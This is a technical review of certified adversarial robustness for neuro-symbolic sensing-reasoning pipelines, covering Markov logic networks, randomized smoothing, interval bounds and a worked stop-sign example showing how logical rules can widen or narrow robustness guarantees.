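# Certified robustness of neuro-symbolic sensing-reasoning pipelines: how logical rules enter the guarantee and whether they enlarge it

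## What a sensing-reasoning pipeline is and what a robustness certificate promises

A sensing-reasoning pipeline is a machine-learning system with two stages. First, several neural networks, called sensors, take the same input, such as a photograph, and each outputs the probability that a simple statement about it is true. Then a logical or probabilistic model, called the reasoning layer, combines those probabilities with known rules to compute the final answer. Such systems are called neuro-symbolic because they join neural networks to explicit symbolic reasoning. A robustness certificate for a pipeline is a proof that no input change below a stated size can alter the answer, or move its probability by more than a stated amount. Researchers want to know whether the rules make it possible to prove more than the neural networks allow on their own.

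### Adversarial perturbations, and why testing does not settle the matter

A neural network that classifies photographs accurately can fail on a photograph altered in ways a person wouldn't notice. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to security research. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade classifiers by solving a minimisation problem to find a harmful change. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". These perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so an engineer learns little about them by adding random noise to test images.

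Road signs are a standard target for attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes Robust Physical Perturbations, an algorithm that designs changes to a real sign that keep working under different physical conditions and can make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. These attacks do not work reliably on commercial systems. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests on such systems in which some published attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than academic work had suggested.

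A proof about small changes to an input requires a definition of "small". The usual definition treats the input as a list of numbers x and the perturbation as a second list η added to it, and measures the size of η with a norm, written ‖η‖_p. With p = 2, the norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number, so a bound of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the standard definition of local robustness, under which a classifier f is locally robust at x if f(x') = f(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖_p ≤ ε. A sticker on a sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it can easily fall outside such a bound even though a driver would ignore it.

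There are two ways to argue that a model meets such a definition. One is to attack the model and see whether the attacks succeed. This approach has a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients, which hid the signal that attack algorithms follow without removing the weakness. Attacks adapted to each defence got past all seven. A later evaluation broke all thirteen defences it tested, which were published between 2018 and 2020. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on the worst perturbations an attack algorithm can find, has held up better. But Brau and colleagues point out that the search for the worst perturbation is only approximate, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

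A certificate instead covers every perturbation within the bound, including those nobody has thought of yet. Robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A heavily trained network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but the certificate guarantees little if that distance is tiny.

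A certificate also establishes only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, a valid certificate may guarantee only that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certificate at a given perturbation bound. These bounds remain modest. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, randomized smoothing, a widely used certification method that averages a network's output over random noise, typically certifies bounds smaller than changes that people already fail to notice.

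### Three sensors and two rules

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) suggest that one cause of this ceiling may be the habit of treating machine learning as purely data-driven, with no use of outside knowledge such as the shape of a stop sign. They add that knowledge explicitly, and the rest of this report uses one of their illustrations as its running example.

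Three sensors look at the same photograph. One outputs the probability that the picture shows a stop sign, another the probability that it contains the printed word "STOP", and another the probability that it contains an octagon. Two rules connect the statements:

- stop sign ⇒ octagon
- the word "STOP" ⇒ stop sign

An implication fails only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The first rule therefore forbids a stop sign without an octagon but allows other octagonal signs. So a low octagon probability counts against "stop sign", and a high probability for the printed word counts in favour of it.

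The design is intended to force an attacker who wants to hide the sign to mislead several networks with one perturbation. But each extra sensor is also an extra target. An attacker who cannot change the stop-sign network's output may still be able to corrupt the octagon network's output, and the rule could then carry that error into the final answer. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly assume an explicit layer of concepts between perception and logic makes a system robust against manipulation. Whether it does depends on how the reasoning layer turns sensor outputs into an answer.

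### Markov logic: from rules to a probability

A possible world is one assignment of true or false to every statement. Three statements give eight possible worlds, and each further statement doubles the number. Real rules have exceptions. Someone may print "STOP" on a billboard, or a truck may hide the corner of a sign. Strict logic would still discard any of the eight worlds that breaks either rule.

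Markov logic networks (MLNs) deal with this by giving each rule a weight. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, describe the idea as softening hard constraints, so that a world which breaks a rule becomes less probable but not impossible. Formally, an MLN is a set of pairs, each consisting of a logical formula and a real number. Once the formulas apply to particular objects (here, a single photograph), the probability of a world is

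P(world) = (1/Z) · exp(sum of the weights of all formulas true in that world).

The partition function Z is the sum of the exponential terms over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Breaking a rule of weight w makes a world e^w times less probable, other things equal. In an illustration by Yang and colleagues, "dog implies animal" has weight 10.5 and "cat implies animal" has weight 5.3, so breaking the first rule makes a world about 36,000 times less probable and breaking the second makes it about 200 times less probable.

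A factor graph is a convenient way to picture such a model. It has a node for each statement, and factors connected to the nodes they involve. Yang and colleagues divide the factors into two groups. Each sensor has an interface factor that carries its output into the graph, while interior factors encode the rules. The graph may also contain interior variables, which are statements that have no sensor of their own and appear only in the rules. The stop-sign example has three nodes, three interface factors, two interior factors and no interior variables.

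It remains to choose the weight of an interface factor. A sensor with output p enters with weight log[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds, and this weight counts in every world where the sensor's statement is true. It is zero for an undecided sensor with p = 1/2, positive above that and negative below. Since exponentiating a log-odds gives back the odds, a true statement simply multiplies the weight of its world by r = p/(1 − p). Write a for the weight of "stop sign ⇒ octagon" and b for the weight of "'STOP' ⇒ stop sign". The eight worlds then have these weights:

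| Stop sign | "STOP" | Octagon | Broken rule | Weight of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | none | e^(a+b) |
| false | false | true | none | r_oct · e^(a+b) |
| true | false | true | none | r_sign · r_oct · e^(a+b) |
| true | true | true | none | r_sign · r_word · r_oct · e^(a+b) |
| true | false | false | stop sign ⇒ octagon | r_sign · e^b |
| true | true | false | stop sign ⇒ octagon | r_sign · r_word · e^b |
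| false | true | false | "STOP" ⇒ stop sign | r_word · e^a |
| false | true | true | "STOP" ⇒ stop sign | r_word · r_oct · e^a |

The pipeline outputs the probability of "stop sign" under this distribution. This probability is the ratio Z1/Z2, where Z1 is the total weight of the four worlds in which "stop sign" is true and Z2 is the total weight of all eight worlds. The output of every MLN pipeline has this form, whatever its rules, and a certificate has to bound this ratio.

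The log-odds weight is useful because, without rules, it makes the pipeline return each sensor's output unchanged. Z2 then factors into one term per sensor, (1 + r_1)(1 + r_2)…(1 + r_n), because every combination of true and false occurs exactly once. Z1 is the same product with r in place of 1 + r for the statement in question. The other terms cancel, and the ratio Z1/Z2 is r/(1 + r), which equals p. Any difference between the pipeline's answer and the sensor's must therefore come from the rules.

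With the two rules in force, the sums in the table simplify to a short formula for the odds of "stop sign":

odds = r_sign · [p_oct + (1 − p_oct) · e^(−a)] / [(1 − p_word) + p_word · e^(−b)].

The numerator in brackets is at most one, so for a positive weight a the octagon rule can only lower the odds. The denominator is also at most one, so the word rule can only raise them. If a and b are zero, both brackets equal one and the odds are the sensor's own. Yang and colleagues treat rule weights such as a and b as settings for the designer to choose, and note that standard algorithms can learn them from data.

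### Weighted model counting and circuits

Many neuro-symbolic systems use a different reasoning layer, weighted model counting, usually with hard rules. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) defines the weighted model count of a formula as the total probability of the worlds that satisfy it, where a world's probability is the product of p for each true statement and 1 − p for each false one. In the running example, four worlds satisfy both rules, and their probabilities sum to (1 − p_sign)(1 − p_word) + p_sign · p_oct. The second term covers the worlds with a stop sign, so dividing it by the whole sum gives the probability of "stop sign" given that the rules hold. The MLN above approaches the same answer as a and b grow without limit. Some systems output the undivided count, as in the paper's driving example, where it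 is the probability that a car's networks, taken together, satisfy "a red light or a car in front implies braking".

Adding up worlds one at a time soon becomes impractical, so the usual approach is to use a circuit. A compiler first rewrites the rules as a graph of AND and OR gates, a step known as knowledge compilation. Replacing AND with multiplication, OR with addition and "not x" with 1 − x then turns the graph into an arithmetic circuit. This replacement is valid only if the graph has the right structure; in particular, the branches of an OR must never be true together. The sum in the previous paragraph is already such a circuit. It adds two products, and its branches cannot both be true because one requires a stop sign and the other requires its absence. The compiler runs once, and each new photograph then needs only a single pass through the circuit. However, the graph can grow exponentially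 with the size of the formula. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that no existing exact compiler can handle the rules of an ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku, which break down into 810 pairwise constraints.

### From label graphs to an end-to-end guarantee

Placing rules on top of a network's scores began as a way to raise ordinary accuracy. In *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs* (2014), Deng, Ding and colleagues criticized standard classifiers for either forcing an image to have exactly one label or judging every label independently, which can label an animal a husky but not a dog. They drew a graph over the labels with two kinds of edge, one for rules like "every husky is a dog" and one for rules like "nothing is both a dog and a cat", and gave zero probability to any assignment that violated an edge. A graph with no edges reduces to independent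 classifiers, the counterpart of the no-rules property above. A follow-up, *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models* (2015), softened the edges for cases where the relation between two labels is uncertain.

Research turned to provable robustness in February 2020, when Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) released *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*. They named the sensing-reasoning pipeline, presented the work of Deng and colleagues as an instance of it, and asked how much a bounded change to the input could change the final probability. In 2021 Gürel and colleagues showed that knowledge rules could improve resistance to actual attacks, but they offered no guarantee. The 2020 paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022 under a new title.

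Its central definition concerns one pipeline and one input X. The pipeline is (C_I, C_E, p)-robust on X if, for every perturbation η with ‖η‖_p ≤ C_I,

|output(X) − output(X + η)| ≤ C_E.

C_I is the bound on the input perturbation, C_E is the largest change allowed in the output probability, and p specifies the norm. The definition limits how much the probability can change but does not guarantee that the decision stays the same. The answer "stop sign" is guaranteed to survive if its probability starts more than C_E above one half. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues therefore count an input as certified when the provable lower bound on the probability of the correct label exceeds 0.5.

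Proving the inequality directly would mean analysing several neural networks and a probabilistic model together. Yang and colleagues split the task into one part for the networks and one for the probabilistic model. Sensing robustness requires that, whenever ‖η‖_p ≤ C_I, the output of sensor i moves by at most some amount C_S^(i). Reasoning robustness requires that, whenever each sensor's output moves by at most its own C_S^(i), the final probability moves by at most C_E. Together, these give the end-to-end guarantee. The 2020 version used a single limit C_S for all sensors. Separate limits work better because the output of a network that detects octagons may move far less than that of one that reads small print, and a shared limit would have to be large enough for the worst sensor.

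The split keeps the guarantee sound but can make it understate the pipeline's robustness. All the sensors receive the same altered photograph, so their errors are linked, and perhaps no single perturbation lowers the octagon probability and raises the word probability by the full amount at once. The reasoning half of the guarantee still covers every combination of changes within the limits, including any that no perturbation can produce.

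Any error in the rules also carries over to the guarantee. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that a formal guarantee serves the user only if the specification captures what the user meant and the symbols keep their intended meaning. They cite a driving model that learns to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both call for stopping. The error is harmless until someone reuses the same concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. They also list a broad research challenge, which is to determine when guarantees on individual components extend to a complete system. For a sensing-reasoning pipeline, the two-part definition gives a sufficient condition for this. The reasoning layer needs only the limits C_S^(i) from the sensing half, and any method that can bound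 the output of a single neural network can supply them.

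## From a perturbed input to intervals on the sensors' outputs

The sensing half of the guarantee requires a lower and an upper limit on each sensor's output that hold for every perturbation within the bound C_I. The range between these limits is the sensor interval. Yang and colleagues compute it with randomized smoothing, one of several available methods. These methods differ in the norm they suit, whether their limits hold with certainty or only with high probability, and how much wider than necessary their intervals are.

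### Randomized smoothing

To smooth a sensor, an engineer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, runs the network on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The smoothed output g is the average of the network's outputs over the noise. The pipeline uses g in place of the network's own output, and the certificate applies to g.

The average is stable because moving the image by η moves all its noisy copies by η. If η is short compared with σ, the old and new distributions of copies largely overlap, so the network's average outputs over them must be close, however erratic the network is.

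The exact limits come from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They asked which function, among all those with the same average at the original image, loses the most when the cloud moves. The answer is a function that equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, with the boundary perpendicular to the movement. Only the position along that one direction then matters, and it follows a normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If a share g of the cloud lies on the side where the function is 1, the boundary is Φ⁻¹(g) standard deviations from the centre. Moving the centre a distance C_I towards the boundary reduces this by C_I/σ, and moving it away adds the same amount. So for every η with ‖η‖₂ ≤ C_I,

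Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(X)) − C_I/σ) ≤ g(X + η) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(X)) + C_I/σ).

Cohen and colleagues proved this for classifiers that give a definite answer. They note that a later result covers any function with values between 0 and 1, which is the version needed for a sensor. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size and design. For the same reason, narrowing the interval requires knowing more about the network than its average.

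The table shows the interval for σ = 0.5, rounded to two decimals.

| Smoothed output g | C_I = 0.25 | C_I = 0.5 | C_I = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 0.24 to 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.02 to 0.98 |

At C_I = 0.5, a sensor output of 0.99 has a lower limit of about 0.91, and an output of 0.90 has a lower limit of about 0.61, so a nine-point gap between the outputs becomes a thirty-point gap between their lower limits. At this bound, the lower limit stays above 0.5 only if the original output is above 0.84.

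The intervals are also asymmetric. The sensor at 0.90 can fall by 0.29 but rise by only 0.09. A single limit C_S on the change, as in the definition of sensing robustness, would have to allow a change of 0.29 in both directions. Passing both ends of the interval to the reasoning layer is therefore better, because it rules out sensor outputs above 0.99.

More noise makes the shift C_I/σ smaller, but it also degrades the image, so g tends to move towards one half. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. With σ = 0.25, a smoothed classifier got 86.6% of the test images right and had a certified accuracy of 57.0% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, the figures fell to 48.0% and 32.2%, but the classifier could certify a few images at a radius of 2.5, where the first could certify none.

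Their remedy is a second smoothed network that chooses σ for each image. The certificate remains valid as long as the chosen σ is provably constant throughout the certified region, so the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. This method beat an earlier adaptive method at most radii, but a fixed σ often did better at the radii that suited it. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 gave 64.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, against 60.6% for the adaptive method. A pipeline designer who cares about only one C_I may therefore do just as well by tuning a fixed σ for each sensor.

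### The limit set by finite sampling

Nobody can compute g exactly for a neural network, so an engineer runs the network on n noisy copies of the input and replaces g with a confidence limit, which is wrong with probability at most α. The resulting certificate is a statement such as "with 99.9% confidence, no perturbation within this bound changes the answer".

This puts a ceiling on the radius, however good the network is. Suppose the network gives the same answer on all n noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that the best lower confidence limit for g is then α^(1/n), so the largest certifiable radius is

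R = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the confidence limit is 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ. More computing power increases R very little, because a radius of 4σ requires about 220,000 noisy copies and 5σ requires about 24 million.

The ceiling is visible in published results. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies, which lowers it to about 3.2σ. For σ = 0.25 the ceiling is a radius of 0.8, and their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 35.3% at 0.75 to zero at 1.0. For σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.6, and the accuracy drops from 11.2% at 1.5 to zero at 1.75. A zero in such a table may therefore reflect the number of copies more than the network's robustness, which matters when comparing a pipeline with a single network at a low σ. Beyond the ceiling a sensor still has an interval, but its lower end is below one half, so a single classifier has no certificate. A reasoning layer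 may still make some use of the interval.

The formula for R applies to counted yes-or-no votes, so a sensor that averages probabilities needs a different confidence limit. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any quantity between 0 and 1, gives one by subtracting √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) from the measured average. The subtracted term is about 0.006 for the same n and α, so the limit is at most 0.994 even when the measured average is 1, and the ceiling on R falls to about 2.5σ. An engineer can avoid this by counting how often the output exceeds one half, but then the smoothed sensor no longer reflects how confident the network was on each copy.

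### Deterministic bounds: intervals and linear relaxations

Other methods analyse the network's arithmetic directly and give limits that hold with certainty. Of these, interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation. It starts with an interval for every pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, so it suits the ∞-norm. For the lower limit of each weighted sum in a layer, IBP takes the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper limit. IBP then applies the usual activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to both ends of the interval. The last layer of a sensor turns a score into a probability. A higher score always means a higher probability, so converting the two ends of the score's interval gives the sensor interval.

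IBP is sound but loose, because it treats units as if they could vary independently. Suppose two hidden units both equal the input x, which lies between 1 and 2, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The true output is always zero, but IBP gives each unit the interval from 1 to 2 and so bounds the output between −1 and 1. These errors build up from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation avoids this error. It bounds each unit with two linear functions of the input, one below the unit's true value and one above it, instead of two numbers. In the example both units are exactly x, so the difference cancels to zero. Only the activation functions now make the bounds looser. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight line above the function is (z + 1)/2, which equals 0.5 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically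 Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, note that these methods scale poorly with network size and can be very conservative. They estimate the range of each hidden unit by sampling, because narrower ranges give a tighter relaxation. This certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods did, but the guarantee holds with at least 99% confidence rather than certainty.

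As De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, a complete verifier finds exact answers by splitting the problem into cases, for instance by whether a ReLU is active, and bounding each case separately until every case is decided. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

How a network was trained therefore matters as much as the verifier. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images. It withstood a strong suite of attacks on 72.4% of the test images at ε = 2/255, but a leading verifier certified none of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. They then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first on attacked images while keeping its own IBP bounds tight. This second network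 withstood the attacks on 68.4% of images, and the verifier certified 65.1%. The loosest bounds are the most useful during training. De Palma attributes this to their smoothness, which makes them easier to optimise.

Another deterministic approach limits how sharply the network's score can change with its input. If the score changes by at most K times the length of the perturbation, then K is a Lipschitz constant, and the score stays within K · C_I of its original value. Computing this interval takes one pass through the network. For an ordinary network, multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a K too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead builds the network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations and shifts, so that K = 1 by construction.

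### The current level for single networks

Rules are worth adding for the guarantee only if the pipeline can beat a good single network. The strongest smoothing results now use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before classification. The smoothing theorem still applies because the diffusion model and the classifier together form one function. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves on this by training the classifier on the images that the diffusion model cleans worst.

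| Dataset | Norm and bound | Source | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ∞-norm, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ∞-norm, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | ∞-norm, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.42 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% |
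| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.5 | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 1.0 | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 2-norm, 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2-norm, 1.0 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 2-norm, 0.5 | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | 79% | 74% |
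| ImageNet | 2-norm, 1.0 | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 2-norm, 2.0 | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | 68% | 40% |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, a specialised design, reaches 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is better than their own network.

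The ImageNet smoothing figures come from only 100 test images, so their margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. For a comparable classifier with a diffusion model in front, Sun and colleagues measured 52.4% at a radius of 1.0. A cautious estimate of the current level at that radius is therefore between the low fifties and the mid-sixties. That is still far above the best deterministic network's 22.4%, though the deterministic certificate needs one pass through the network instead of 10,000. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also finds that smoothing with diffusion models remains ahead on ImageNet, but it takes 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

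Results for the two norms are not directly comparable, but a 2-norm certificate can be converted into an ∞-norm one. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 2/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 0.43. A certificate for a 2-norm radius of 0.5 therefore covers every ∞-norm perturbation of 2/255. Smoothing thus certifies at least 62.8% of images at 2/255, close to the 65.1% that Melis and colleagues reached with a method designed for the ∞-norm. Cohen and colleagues note that a 2-norm radius of 1.0 is large enough to include changing 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

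These networks classify images into ten to a thousand categories, whereas a sensor makes one yes-or-no prediction, which may be easier or harder to certify. A fair test of the rules therefore requires comparing a pipeline with a single network on the same images, with equally good training and smoothing for both.

### One failure probability for many sensors

With smoothing, each sensor's interval has a small chance of being wrong, and one wrong interval can invalidate the pipeline's certificate. The road-sign pipeline of Yang and colleagues has 25 sensors, 12 for types of sign and 13 for attributes such as shape. If each interval had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 2.5%.

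By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. Allowing each of the 25 sensors a failure chance of 0.001/25 = 0.00004 therefore keeps the total at most 0.001. Yang and colleagues cite the union bound but use the formula 1 − (1 − 0.001)^(1/25), which is exact for independent failures and gives practically the same value, 0.00004002.

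The union bound is the safer justification because it does not require independence. Sun and colleagues use it to combine their two smoothed networks, and note that the result holds even if both certificates use correlated noise samples. A pipeline can therefore run all 25 sensors on the same noisy copies of a photograph instead of generating new ones for each sensor, although every network must still process every copy.

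With 100,000 noisy copies, the stricter share lowers the ceiling on the radius only slightly, from about 3.8σ to about 3.7σ, and roughly 47% more copies would restore it. If an interval uses separate confidence limits for its lower and upper ends, the share must be halved again, which has a similarly small effect. Deterministic intervals avoid the problem.

### The box assumption and collective certificates

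With n sensors, the intervals form an n-dimensional box, whose corners are the combinations in which every sensor's output is at one end of its interval. Yang and colleagues certify the reasoning layer against the whole box, including any combinations that no single perturbation can produce. Manginas and colleagues describe the same box for circuits, then turn to a method that bounds the whole system without first computing intervals for the sensors. Like IBP, certifying against the whole box can be pessimistic because it treats quantities that depend on the same input as if they were independent.

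Suppose the octagon sensor depends only on the rim of the sign and the word sensor only on the centre, and both have a smoothed output of 0.90, with σ = 0.5 and C_I = 0.5. The box allows both outputs to fall to 0.61 at once. But under the 2-norm, an attacker has to divide one perturbation budget between the two regions, because the squared lengths of the two parts can add up to at most C_I². Using the whole budget on the rim lowers the octagon sensor's output to 0.61 and leaves the word sensor's at 0.90. An equal split gives each region a perturbation of length 0.35, and neither output falls below about 0.72.

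This advantage disappears under the ∞-norm, because an attacker has no shared budget to divide and can do the maximum damage to both regions at once. If the sensors read separate regions and each interval is exact, the box is not pessimistic.

The box formed by the sensors' intervals also cannot be tightened under the 2-norm if only the smoothed outputs are known. In the worst case of Cohen and colleagues, the network has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Several sensors could have such boundaries, all perpendicular to the same direction, and a single perturbation would then push each sensor's output to the end of its interval. With some of the boundaries reversed, the perturbation would reach any other corner of the box. A tighter certificate therefore needs more information about the networks, such as which pixels each one uses. In practice, sensors for related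 features may respond to the same parts of an image, and an attack on one attribute can spread to others, so the box may sometimes be close to the set of outputs that an attack can actually produce.

Schuchardt and colleagues introduced collective robustness certificates in 2021 for models that make many predictions from one input, such as a label for every node in a network of linked documents. A collective certificate bounds how many predictions a single perturbation can change, whereas certifying each prediction separately in effect lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each one. The 2021 certificate relies on locality, because each prediction in the models they studied depends only on nearby nodes, and an attacker who uses up the allowed perturbation in one area cannot also perturb others. Their later work extended the idea to models in which each output depends mostly,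 but not entirely, on one part of the input. The later method smooths each output with its own pattern of noise, which is weaker in the parts of the input that matter most to that output and stronger elsewhere.

A sensing-reasoning pipeline would need a modified certificate that accounts for which sensors stay correct, not just how many, because losing the octagon sensor and losing the word sensor affect the final probability differently. The certificate would have to find the worst final probability over all the ways of dividing one perturbation among the sensors. It would also need sensors that examine limited parts of the image, whereas a network that recognises whole stop signs normally uses all of it.

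## How rules widen or narrow the guarantee

Rules widen the guarantee when they tie the answer to sensors whose outputs the attacker can barely change, and narrow it when the attacker controls those outputs. The effect depends on the rule's type and strength, and on the worst-case outputs of the sensors it connects.

### What each kind of rule does to the probabilities

When a rule reduces the weight of the possible worlds that break it, the remaining worlds become more probable. Yang and colleagues use four kinds of rule in their pipelines.

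| Kind of rule | Example | Worlds that lose weight | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | stop sign ⇒ octagon | stop sign without an octagon | lowers "stop sign", raises "octagon" |
| Hierarchy | gorilla ⇒ great ape | gorilla that is not a great ape | lowers "gorilla", raises "great ape" |
| Exclusion | not both great ape and siamang | both at once | lowers both |
| Arithmetic consistency | yesterday's price and the percentage change must give today's price | all combinations of numbers that do not fit | raises the readings that fit together |

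Breaking a rule of weight w shrinks a world's weight by the factor k = e^(−w). On its own, the implication A ⇒ B multiplies the odds of A by p_B + (1 − p_B)k and divides the odds of B by (1 − p_A) + p_A·k. Both factors are at most one, so A can only lose probability and B can only gain it. Hierarchy rules are implications from a narrow class to a broader one. An exclusion between A and B multiplies the odds of A by (1 − p_B) + p_B·k and the odds of B by (1 − p_A) + p_A·k.

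Yang and colleagues (2020) describe an attack that tries to get a photograph of a gorilla classified as a siamang, a kind of lesser ape. Suppose the attack raises the siamang sensor to 0.90, while the great-ape sensor stays at 0.95 and the lesser-ape sensor at 0.05. With k = e^(−3), or about 0.05, the rule that nothing is both a great ape and a siamang lowers the probability of "siamang" to 0.47. Adding the rule "siamang ⇒ lesser ape" lowers it to 0.08. These rules give no such protection if the attack targets "chimpanzee" instead, because a chimpanzee is also a great ape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy cannot separate gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans once the attack has completely fooled the gorilla sensor.

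Some sets of rules can never raise the guaranteed probability of a class. For road signs, Yang and colleagues use rules of the form "this class of sign has this attribute" and rules that exclude pairs of attributes, such as two different shapes. If a class appears only on the left of implications, setting it to true can violate a rule but can never satisfy one that was violated, so the class's probability after reasoning cannot exceed its sensor's output. Such rules help to prove that a class is absent, but to prove that it is present, the pipeline needs another constraint, such as "exactly one of these classes is present". Under that constraint, evidence against the other classes raises the probability of the correct one. For example, with two classes, if the correct class's sensor output may fall to 0.4 and the other's cannot rise above 0.2, the correct class still has a guaranteed probability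 of 0.73.

Arithmetic rules leave fewer consistent answers than a hierarchy does. In Yang and colleagues' application to financial news, sensors extract a company's closing price on two consecutive days, the direction of the change and its percentage. Prices of $50 and $52 fit "up" and "4%". If an attack changes the first reading to $60, the numbers no longer fit, and the rules favour the original reading. An attack that doubles both prices would go undetected, since $100 and $104 also give a rise of 4%. A hierarchy leaves more than one consistent answer, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may favour the wrong one when many sensors are attacked. In their 2020 experiments on primate photographs, the benefit of the rules shrank as the share of attacked sensors grew.

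### The stop sign worked through

In the running example, the attacker can lower the stop-sign sensor's output to 0.3 but can't lower the octagon or word sensor's output below 0.9. Without rules, the guaranteed probability of "stop sign" is 0.30 and there is no certificate. Giving both rules weight 3 makes k = e^(−3) ≈ 0.0498.

The formula for the odds of "stop sign" increases with each of the three sensor outputs, so the worst case is the corner where all three are at their lower ends. The stop-sign sensor contributes odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.429. The octagon rule multiplies them by 0.9 + 0.1k = 0.905, and the word rule divides them by 0.1 + 0.9k = 0.145:

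odds = 0.429 × 0.905 / 0.145 = 2.68, so the probability is 2.68/3.68 ≈ 0.73.

The pipeline now has a certificate for an answer that the stop-sign sensor alone could not support. The word rule accounts for all of the gain. By itself, it would raise the guaranteed probability from 0.30 to 0.75, while the octagon rule by itself would lower it to 0.28.

The octagon rule helps certify the opposite answer, "not a stop sign." Suppose an attacker wants the pipeline to read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, and can raise the stop-sign sensor to 0.7 but the octagon and word sensors to no more than 0.1. With both rules, the highest possible probability of "stop sign" falls from 0.70 to 0.27, so "not a stop sign" is certified. With the word rule alone, it would be 0.72. Removing the octagon rule would therefore gain two points on stop signs but lose this certificate.

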